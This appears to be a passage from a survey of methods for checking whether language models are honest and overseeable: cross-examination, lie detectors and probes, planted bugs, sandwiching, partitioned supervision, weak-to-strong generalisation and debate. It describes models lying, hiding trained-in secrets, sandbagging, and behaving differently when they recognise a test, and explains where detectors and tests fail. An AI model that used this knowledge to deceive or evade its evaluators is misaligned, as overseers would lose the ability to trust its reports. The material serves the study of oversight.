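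Or the model may have recognised the letter as a forgery and lied to please the dealer. To check, the examiner could remove the reason to lie by asking about the letter again without mentioning that a dealer hopes to sell it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a model believes a statement if the model reliably asserts it when the prompt is changed just enough to remove the pressure to deny it.

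### One language model questions another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri et al., 2023) automated cross-examination using early-2023 models, far weaker than today's. One model, the examinee, made a factual claim. Another, the examiner, sent it a batch of questions, read the replies and asked follow-ups for up to five rounds, then judged the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, but when the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, it answered Hymenaeus. The examiner rejected the original claim.

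In two of the three pairings, the same model played both roles under different instructions, so the examiner knew no more than the examinee. It asked between six and seven questions on average. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations and found several strategies:

- In about 60% of them, the examiner turned the claim back into a question.
- It often asked about implications. If Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, for example, he should be known for directing.
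- ChatGPT broke the claim into smaller questions in about 75% of its examinations, but GPT-3 did so in only 10%. To check which of the four Pevensie children in the Narnia books is the second oldest, the examiner asked for their birth order and their ages.
- In about 30%, the examiner asked for outside evidence, which seems weaker because a model can invent a source.

They tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the method rejected 76% to 84% of the false claims, depending on the collection. Between 82% and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims. Telling it to say "I don't know" when unsure caught 52% to 67%, but as few as 49% of the answers flagged this way were wrong.

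The experiment gives less support to the idea that each question should depend on the last reply. Cohen and colleagues report that removing the follow-up rounds lowered GPT-3's score on one collection from 78.0 to 68.3. The score combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that are right. But the 78.0 comes from a vote over three examinations, while a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also ran only once per claim, nearly all of the drop came from dropping the vote. On another collection, the single-run scores were 72.2 with follow-ups and 68.3 without, so follow-ups may help a little.

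Longer questioning can also do harm. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and had a language model review each piece. Letting the reviewer question the author and then review the work again raised the share of errors found by 8 percentage points, but it also raised the average number of false findings per piece from 5.2 to 8.5. Reviewers that had run out of real errors made some up, and some began to criticise the conversation instead of the work. The experiment is small, but an examiner told to find contradictions could easily make the same mistakes.

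Some false claims survived cross-examination because the examinee gave other wrong answers that were consistent with them. In about 80% of the sampled cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the examinee had learned a large set of false facts that agree with each other.

In one examination, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners with four edges at each, but both statements are true of a cube. Asking how many faces an octahedron has might have exposed the error. Every edge joins two corners, so eight corners with three edges each make 12 edges, and for a solid like this the corners minus the edges plus the faces must equal 2. If the examinee had correctly answered eight, the total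 would have been $8 - 12 + 8 = 4$, but if it had kept describing a cube, it would have answered six and its answers would have stayed consistent.

Claims that the models made up on request were easier to catch. When Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for false answers, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica, cross-examination rejected between 87% and 99% of them. False answers would presumably be harder to catch if the model also gave misleading answers under cross-examination to protect them.

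### Questions built from an explanation

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's explanation of its answer by asking the model follow-up questions. The tool breaks the original question and the explanation into short subject-verb-object facts. It looks for facts that share a term, then has a language model turn them into yes/no questions. It also works out which reply the explanation implies. If the model being tested replies differently, it has contradicted itself.

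In one example, a dinner guest donates items for an auction, another hands out flyers, and the question is who is giving. The model generates an explanation that the first guest is giving items and the second is giving information, then chooses the second guest. The tool generates two questions for the model. It predicts a yes to whether donating items implies giving items, and a no to whether donating items is giving, because the model didn't choose the donor. These predictions are hard to reconcile, so an attentive reader could have seen that the explanation was faulty before asking the model either question.

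Villa and colleagues measured the quality of the questions, not how many contradictions they exposed. Human raters checked whether each question could reveal a contradiction and whether the expected reply was right. The best version of the tool produced 18 top-rated questions in 40 attempts (45%), compared with 23 in 60 (38%) for a language model that wrote the questions unaided. The tool failed to produce a usable question more often, but a program can detect and discard those failures, which widens the gap to 18 of 28 (64%) against 23 of 56 (41%). However, Villa and colleagues chose the best version of each method from many tried on the same 20 explanations, so the figures probably overstate how well both work. All the explanations came from Flan-UL2, an old and fairly weak model.

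Villa and colleagues accept that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, because a model can defend a made-up reason without contradicting itself. Miles Turpin and colleagues had earlier tested faithfulness more directly by swapping personal details, such as the two guests' religions. If the model still picks the guest of the same religion after the swap, but its explanation mentioned only what each guest did, the explanation has left out something that affected its choice.

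### Catching lies with unrelated questions

A model that has just lied may answer unrelated questions differently from one that has not. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) used this to build a lie detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer under an ordinary prompt, which excludes honest mistakes. After each answer, they asked 48 fixed yes/no questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation. One question was whether Venezuela is in Asia, another was whether it is ever wrong to lie, and a third was in a made-up language. A simple statistical classifier then used the 48 replies to estimate the probability that the original answer was a lie.

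The classifier was trained on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, which had been told either to lie or to be truthful. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5. On new topics, the AUC was above 0.99. Without retraining, the classifier had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.80 on two other models. On five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie, its AUC ranged from 0.46 to 1.00.

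More natural lies were harder to detect. In role-plays that gave GPT-3.5 a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog, the AUC was 0.76. When the model went along with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. This second figure rose to 0.74 when the classifier used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of the word it chose.

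The detector's score closely tracks how likely the model is to lie again in the same conversation, rather than whether its answer is false. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still rated the wrong answers as unlikely to be lies. So it is little help in catching mistakes a model makes out of ignorance.

### Later tests of lie detectors

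In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retested the unrelated questions on newer models, retraining the classifier for each one. On lies that a prompt had asked for, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.85. It fell to 0.50, the same as guessing, on models they had trained to hide something. One such model assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when it translates her words into French, but denies knowing her gender. Training can't be the whole reason for the drop, because the classifier also did poorly when a prompt produced the same secrecy about gender.

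Asking a model directly whether it lied seems more promising now than in 2023, when Pacchiardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 never admitted it. A model that denies lying may still give the admission a higher probability than an honest model would. Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, added one of their own, and asked each whether it had responded truthfully. They scored each answer by how probable "No" was compared with "Yes". The median AUC was 0.91, about the same as for a probe, a classifier applied to the model's internal activity. In Cooney and colleagues' earlier tests, a probe that used a similar question reached 0.75.

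Part of the improvement may come from the choice of cases, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could recognise in the model's written reasoning. Their probe also did badly on a model trained to underperform at maths, with an AUC of 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They suggest that the model doesn't always believe it has the behaviour, in which case its denial comes from ignorance about itself and isn't a lie.

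The effect of the extra question also varies between model families. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that asking it before reading a probe helped on two of three datasets for Llama models but made the probe somewhat less accurate for Qwen models.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied falsehoods that the researchers hadn't trained into the models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they appear to know the truth. Asking a censored model to classify its own answers detected falsehoods nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to classify them. But none of the techniques the researchers tried for getting honest answers eliminated all the false ones.

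### Using these methods without an answer key

Almost all of these success rates depend on an answer key. Cohen and colleagues checked the examiner's verdicts against known answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues used known answers to identify the lies, and Casademunt and colleagues used facts gathered from an uncensored model. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) finds that replies to follow-up questions are good predictors of whether an answer is correct, but its predictors were also trained on marked answers. Villa and colleagues had human ratings of the questions but no key for the errors.

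Without an answer key, an examiner can't measure how often the method raises a false alarm. In the first of the four collections that Cohen and colleagues used, ChatGPT was wrong on 19% of its claims, and the reported figures imply that cross-examination rejected about 3% of the correct ones. In another, ChatGPT was wrong on 54% of its claims, and cross-examination rejected about 15% of the correct ones. If a model were wrong on only 1% of its claims, about one rejection in five would be justified at the lower false-alarm rate and one in 19 at the higher. An examiner facing a new kind of question wouldn't know which rate to expect. The classifier of Pacchiardi and colleagues has a similar problem, because the score at which it should report a lie differs between settings, and choosing that score requires marked examples.

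An explicit contradiction, like the one about the merchant's move to Prague, avoids this problem because anyone can check it. A model's reply to a question in a made-up language has no error that a person could recognise, and it is evidence only because similar replies accompanied lies in the training data.

Even the answer key is uncertain in a test of a lie detector. To label an answer a lie, a researcher must first show that the model believed something else, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this is already a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method can detect in at least one setting, which would exclude the lies of a model that never revealed its real belief.

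## Asking questions to which the examiner already holds the answer

An examiner who already knows the answer to a question can recognise a wrong answer at once, without having to wait for the model to contradict itself. Known answers are scarce on tasks where the model is stronger than its examiners, but an examiner can sometimes get round this by choosing the answer first and building the question from it.

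The clearest example comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak examiner questions a powerful solver that may be lying. The solver might have to show whether two networks, each with a few hundred numbered points, are isomorphic, meaning that renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. If they are, the solver can prove it by giving the renumbering, which the examiner can check link by link. If they aren't, nobody knows a short certificate that works in general. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) that the solver can instead convince the examiner by answering questions.

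Blum and Kannan's program checker uses this method on a program. The examiner secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, shuffles its numbering and asks the solver which network it was. If the solver falsely claimed that the networks were different, it can only guess, so the false claim has a $(1/2)^{20}$ chance, or about one in a million, of surviving 20 rounds.

For the protocol to work, the examiner must be able to make questions with known answers, which is easy here because the examiner tossed the coin. The solver must also have no way to get the answer except through the ability it claims to have. Rubinfeld and de Castro (2017) stress in *Lecture 6* that the coin tosses must stay hidden, because a solver that could see them would pass every round. A careless shuffle would be just as bad. If the examiner swapped only two numbers each time, the solver could recognise the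 original without being able to tell the networks apart in general.

In theory the examiner doesn't need secrecy. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that protocols with public coin tosses are as powerful as those with secret ones, but the public protocols need a different kind of question. Two different networks with $n$ points have up to $2 \times n!$ renumbered versions between them, while two copies of the same network have at most $n!$. The examiner sets a random condition and asks the solver for a renumbered version that meets it. Such a version is more likely to exist if there are twice as many candidates. This method relies on exact counting, and few of the questions people ask an AI system have anything similar to count.

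A more important difference for AI is that the examiner has to infer how well the model would answer questions outside the test. If a solver keeps passing the graph test, its claim about those two networks is almost certainly true, but a language model that answers a hundred known questions correctly has only shown that it can answer those hundred.

### Planting errors for a model to find

Suppose a developer wants a model to review code that people can't review well. To test it, someone can break working code and ask the model what is wrong. Breaking code is much easier than finding a bug in it, so the person setting the question doesn't need to be as good a reviewer as the model.

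McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this method at OpenAI to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes criticisms of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked them to make sure that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

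The planted bugs made the contractors better judges. Someone reading a criticism of unfamiliar code may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is right, or whether the critic has missed something serious. A contractor who has a description of the planted bug can check whether the criticism mentions it. Contractors agreed with one another less often when they compared criticisms of unmodified code, and training on those comparisons produced worse critics.

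CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think better reviewers surely exist. They attribute most of the gap to three causes, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of particular software libraries, for example), and some bugs were hard to spot.

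A critic's success rate on planted bugs isn't enough to work out how many natural bugs it missed, because natural bugs may be harder to find. Suppose a critic finds 80 of 100 planted bugs, along with 40 natural bugs that people confirm. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the code contained about 50, and the critic missed ten. If the critic finds natural bugs only half as often as planted ones, the code contained about 100, and it missed 60.

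McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on both planted and natural bugs. Raters preferred model-written criticisms to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on code with natural ones. However, a person had already caught the natural bugs, so that comparison favoured the human reviewers. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average, but people had invented them. Neither set represents the bugs that matter most for oversight, which models produce and people miss.

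The closest evidence on those comes from ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in it, even though most of the tasks weren't about code. This suggests the skill carries over, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many errors the data contained. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones.

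### Asking where the error is

A model asked only whether a solution contains an error can be right half the time by guessing, but an examiner who knows where the error is can also ask for its location. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five collections of long solutions assembled for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a precise grammar. Experts checked the solutions and described the errors. Models made some of the errors unintentionally, and experts or models wrote others deliberately.

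Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often the best model's and the human experts' descriptions of an error matched the answer key's.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |
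| Answers about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Answers about surgery | 82% | 85% |

The human figure for the medical exam comes from a single clinician, so a panel might have done better. The surgery figure is a majority vote of three.

Recognizing that a solution is flawed and finding the error turned out to be different skills. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. An examiner who asked only whether each solution was correct would have missed this difference.

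On the science questions, the best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. That score probably understates how well it did, because even when Recchia and colleagues showed OpenAI's o3 the correct solution next to the flawed one, o3's description of the error matched the answer key only 79% of the time. At least some of the remaining mismatches probably come from errors that can reasonably be located in more than one place, or from the model that compared the descriptions.

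### Sandwiching: hiding the answers from the examiner

Researchers can also use known answers to test a method of questioning, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for alignment research. Ajeya Cotra described this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of the experts who mark the results. The experts step in only once the non-experts are satisfied with their work. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that the experts can tell them afterwards how they did.

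Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version at Anthropic. Each participant answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes, and another 100 without it. One group answered questions from MMLU, the general exam. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from QuALITY, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story.

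| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Majority vote of participants with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants who used the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, partly by cross-examining it. Some turned each answer option into a true-or-false question and asked it in a fresh conversation. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

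They also became overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, which was higher than their accuracy. In 84 cases the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, and only 81% of those answers were right. Without the answer key, the participants would have had no reason to suspect that nearly a fifth of their most certain answers were wrong.

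The experiment is small and easier than the real problem. Each group had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each because that person did better alone than the model did. An existing answer key stood in for the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the work to the second, so this feedback probably didn't raise the scores much. But it meant they didn't have to do the hardest part of overseeing a superhuman system, which is deciding without feedback that a method is reliable enough to use.

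### Experts who can only rule answers out

For some questions no single person knows the answer, but many people know part of it. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgements like this.

Suppose each question has $K$ options, and a different specialist is responsible for each option. For every question, the examiner picks one option at random and asks its specialist whether it is correct. A "yes" gives the examiner an ordinary label, while a "no" only rules out that option.

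Now take the questions on which a specialist ruled an option out. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $q$ the rate at which it picks the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of $K-1$ wrong options, and each of these was equally likely to be the one ruled out. So

$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad A = 1 - (K-1)q.$$

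With four options and $q = 10\%$, the model is wrong three times as often as it is caught, so it is wrong on 30% of questions and right on 70%.

The test is sound if the specialist is right, because each ruled-out pick is then a real error. It is incomplete, but with four options it catches one error in three on average, so the examiner can work out the total number of errors. The consistency checks on forecasts don't allow this, because nobody knows what share of a forecaster's errors leads to a contradiction.

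The formula assumes that the ruled-out option is chosen uniformly at random from the wrong ones. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and otherwise always picks the most tempting wrong option. If specialists could choose which option to rule out and always chose an absurd one that the model never picks, its estimated accuracy would be 100%. If they always ruled out the tempting option, $q$ would be 30% and the estimate would be 10%. Picking the option at random before asking the specialist prevents both errors.

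Ruling out one option also carries less information than giving the answer. To get an equally precise estimate, the examiner needs

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

ruled-out options for every ordinary label. For a model with 70% accuracy and four options, that is about four. For a model with 20% accuracy and 16 options, it is 71.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers, mostly using the small model GPT-5-nano. On medical exam questions with four options, 300 ruled-out options gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the average was 77%, close to the 78% from the key, but the estimates from the three runs had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Combining 300 ordinary labels with nine times as many ruled-out options also gave 78%, with a typical error of 1.8 points, down from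 2.4 for the ordinary labels alone. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports sorted into 16 industries. The ruled-out options alone gave 11%, with a typical error of 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19%.

Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to score the agents found by two programs that automatically search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. However, the researchers tried both $1-q$ and the corrected accuracy as the score and reported whichever worked better, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

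Yin and colleagues generated all the "ruled-out" labels from the answer keys, without any cardiologists or financial analysts, so the experiments confirm the formula but don't show how reliably specialists can rule options out. Specialists' mistakes matter most when the model is very accurate. Suppose a model is right on 99% of four-option questions, and 1% of the options that specialists rule out are actually correct. The model will then pick a ruled-out option about 1.3% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases the specialist is wrong. The formula gives an accuracy of 96%, so the model seems to make four times as many errors as it really does.

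The method also needs a list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. When a large online service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can often say whether the fault is in theirs. The options for a research plan are harder to identify.

### Do results on easy questions carry over to hard ones?

In the graph protocol, the test questions are about the same two networks as the claim, so they can't be easier than the problem that matters. Similarly, an examiner can multiply two large primes and ask the model to recover them. The examiner knows the answer for certain, even though they would find it hard to factor the product themselves. But most hard questions can't be constructed from their answers. People can mainly mark questions they can answer, so a test made from those questions will tend to be too easy.

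Training raises the same problem. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a developer trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hopes that it learns the task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its confident answers when the labels disagreed, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was above its supervisor but below its own full ability.

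Researchers usually report how much of the gap between the supervisor's score and the strong model's potential score the strong model closes. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels and would score 80% when trained on correct ones. The strong model has then closed half of the gap. Measuring the 80% requires correct labels for the hard task. A developer training a superhuman model wouldn't have them, and would have to assume that the share is about the same as on tasks where it can be measured.

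That assumption could fail for at least two reasons. First, Yin and colleagues note that the strong model may be drawing on knowledge it already has, which the weak labels only bring out. GPT-4 could have gained that knowledge from text written by people who understood the task, but there may be no such text about a task beyond human ability. Second, the supervisor's errors may follow a pattern. A strong model can ignore random mistakes in its labels because they have no pattern to learn, but it can learn a consistent bias as easily as it learns the task.

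A related approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, trains a model to evaluate answers to easy problems and then uses it to evaluate answers to harder ones. It relies on answers being easier to evaluate than to produce, which is a safe assumption for factorisation but a doubtful one for forecasting.

The experiments with planted errors give mixed evidence. CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs in code, and it still found errors in other kinds of work. But in FindTheFlaws, the best model identified 77% of the errors in one set of arguments about programs and only 40% in a second set, where the arguments reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The two sets used the same kind of program and differed only in the type of error. Human experts also did much worse on the second set, and they often disagreed about what the errors were, so part of the drop may come from an unreliable answer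 key. Still, an examiner who had tested the model only on the first set would have badly overestimated its performance on the second.

As a precaution, the examiner can sort the known questions by difficulty and check whether accuracy falls as they get harder. A fall is a warning, but even if accuracy holds steady, the model may still fail on questions slightly harder than the hardest one anybody can mark.

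### Can the model tell a test from real use?

The graph protocol also requires that the solver can't infer the answer from how the examiner made the question. For a language model, the corresponding risk is evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $e$ when it takes a task to be real and never when it takes it to be a test. Let $d$ be the share of test tasks that it takes for tests, and $g$ the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. The examiner measures a rate of $(1-d)e$, while users experience $(1-g)e$. If $d$ is 80% and $g$ is 20%, users experience four times the measured rate of misbehaviour. If $d$ and $g$ are equal, the measurement is correct, however often the model suspects a test. The examiner therefore needs to know how well the model can tell tests from real use, not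 just how often it suspects a test.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often distinguish transcripts of current safety evaluations from transcripts of real deployments. Their benchmark measures how reliably models do this, and researchers can also use it to find out which evaluations are easiest to recognise.

The measurements are sensitive to the source of the transcripts and the wording of the question. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in their results came from the choice of model that generated the deployment transcripts, enough to change which subject models ranked as most aware. A subject might partly be recognising another model's writing style, which would raise or lower its score for reasons unrelated to testing. Prompts chosen because they drew out high awareness in one model could do little better than chance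 on another, so a low score may mean only that the researchers used the wrong prompt.

Planted errors may also be recognizable as planted. McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly at this, but performance improved steadily with size. A model can detect tampering by finding the bug, which is the skill the test is meant to measure, so this result isn't necessarily a flaw in the test. But a larger model might also notice that one line doesn't read like the rest, and could then find planted bugs without being equally good at finding natural ones.

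Recognising a test doesn't help a model that lacks the knowledge to answer, except when nearly all the code in the test contains a planted bug. A model that recognises such a test can do well by always reporting a problem, but the same habit would produce false alarms in real use. Including plenty of unaltered code in the test exposes this habit.

The safest way to hide a test is to choose it after the model has answered. Partitioned supervision allows this because the specialists don't have to alter the question. An examiner could let the model do its ordinary work, pick some of its answers at random, and then ask specialists to rule options out. The model couldn't tell which answers would be checked because, as with the coin in the graph protocol, nobody would have made the choice when it answered. A model that suspected any of its work might be checked could still change its behavior,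 but it would have to behave well all the time.

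## Debate: letting a rival model choose the question

A cross-examiner who knows less than the model may never think of the question that would expose its error, but a rival model of equal ability is more likely to. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two models to argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Training rewards each model for winning, which pushes it to look for the weakest point in the other's case. The judge only has to settle the last, smallest point on which the debaters still disagree, without having to answer the original question or think of any questions.

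*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and its rival claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it line by line. The rival disputes one line, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the rival replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can look up the version number without reading the program.

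### Finding one bad step in a million

Suppose two models run the same million-step calculation and get different results. The judge can check any single step but cannot repeat the whole calculation.

The models agree on the starting numbers, so the judge asks each of them what the numbers were after step 500,000. If their answers differ, they diverged in the first half, and the judge keeps that half. Otherwise, the judge keeps the second half. Either way, the models agree at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree at its end, so the judge can halve it again in the same way. Because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, about 20 questions narrow the dispute to one step. The judge then works out that step by hand and finds that at least one of the models is wrong.

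A model that made no mistakes can't lose this contest, so training on the judge's verdicts rewards being right. But winning doesn't prove that a model's final result is correct, because it could have made a different mistake later. And if both models make the same mistake, they have nothing to dispute.

### How far a perfect debate could reach

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, in principle, a judge limited to quick checks can use a debate to decide any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, however long the computation takes. A judge who gets a single written proof, with nobody to challenge it, can handle only problems whose answers have short proofs, such as finding the factors of a number.

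The extra reach comes from the exchange of arguments. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the condition for an answer $y$ to question $x$ to be correct as

$$\exists p_1\, \forall r_1\, \exists p_2\, \forall r_2 \dots \exists p_n\, \forall r_n:\quad v(x, p_1, r_1, \dots, p_n, r_n) = y.$$

In words, there is an opening argument $p_1$ such that, for every reply $r_1$, there is a further argument $p_2$, and so on, until the judge $v$ rules for $y$. A forced win in chess has the same structure, since White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move that keeps the win. Checking every possible debate would take far too long, but if both debaters argue perfectly, the judge only has to follow one.

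The proof assumes that the debaters always find the best argument, which can take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never gets the final point wrong. Lechner and colleagues doubt that the first assumption holds for real AI systems. They expect that even a superhuman system won't solve the hardest cases of such problems, and that its advantage over people will come mainly from having learned things about the world that people haven't.

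### Flaws that neither side can find

Halving works on the million-step calculation because each model can give the numbers at any step. Many arguments can't be checked this way. For example, a quick test shows that the product of two huge secret primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The widely used RSA encryption system depends on that difficulty.

A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and the rival knows this but can't tell which one. If it picks at random, it has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the dishonest debater can then divide that range into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the rival has a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the false claim every time.

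This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after such arguments had come up naturally in debate experiments. It is serious for any search for revealing questions, because in these cases a revealing question exists, but even an examiner as capable as the dishonest model can't find it.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computing. But the debaters can no longer go straight to the disputed point, which is the main convenience of debate. In the software example, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

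### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into parts. Her rival Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be wrong, and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then lists a few subclaims that would settle the question.
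3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is to be true.
4. Those probabilities imply a new probability for the claim under dispute. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and Bob loses the same number. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points to him.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
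6. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and the ruling takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Alice also gets a small initial reward if Bob's first probability favours her answer. In practice, a random draw from Bob's probabilities replaces the new probability in step 4, which gives the same result on average.

Each round is therefore a consistency check on Bob, and the judge's final ruling is the anchor.

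In the example with the secret primes, Bob can now win without finding a factor. He knows that the number isn't prime, so he gives Alice's claim a probability of almost zero. When she lists her ten ranges, he says that exactly one of them contains a factor and that he doesn't know which, so each of her subclaims has a 90% chance of being true. His answers are consistent. Alice can only gain by picking a subclaim for which 90% is wrong in a direction she can predict. Suppose she bets that 90% is too low for a subclaim, and the judge could then check it. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, she gains

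$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice has hidden the flaw from herself as well, so she can't profit from knowing where it is.

The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice from a stubborn Bob. Suppose eight of 12 studies soundly support a drug, and Alice claims that most of the 12 do. Bob says this is only 20% likely, and Alice replies that his probability is too low. If Bob then rates the eight studies fairly, his ratings imply that her claim is almost certain, and she gains about 0.8. If he sticks to 20%, his ratings have to make it 80% likely that her claim fails, which requires at least two of the eight to be unsound. The expected number of unsound studies among the eight is then at least 1.6, so Bob must give at least one of them a 20% or higher chance of being unsound. Alice picks that study, the judge reads it, and she gains at least 0.2.

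The protocol multiplies the points at stake each round. If the multiplier is four, the 0.2 is worth 0.8, so Bob gains nothing by delaying the correction.

### Why the argument must be stable

The multiplier of four in the drug example comes from the expected number of unsound studies. If each of the eight good studies has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being unsound, that number is at most $8\epsilon$. Overturning the majority takes at least two unsound studies, so the chance of that is at most $8\epsilon/2 = 4\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown of a claim into subclaims $\rho$-stable if the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are correlated. In the drug example, $\rho = 4$.

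An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true is much less stable. If exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, each subclaim has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so $\rho = 10$.

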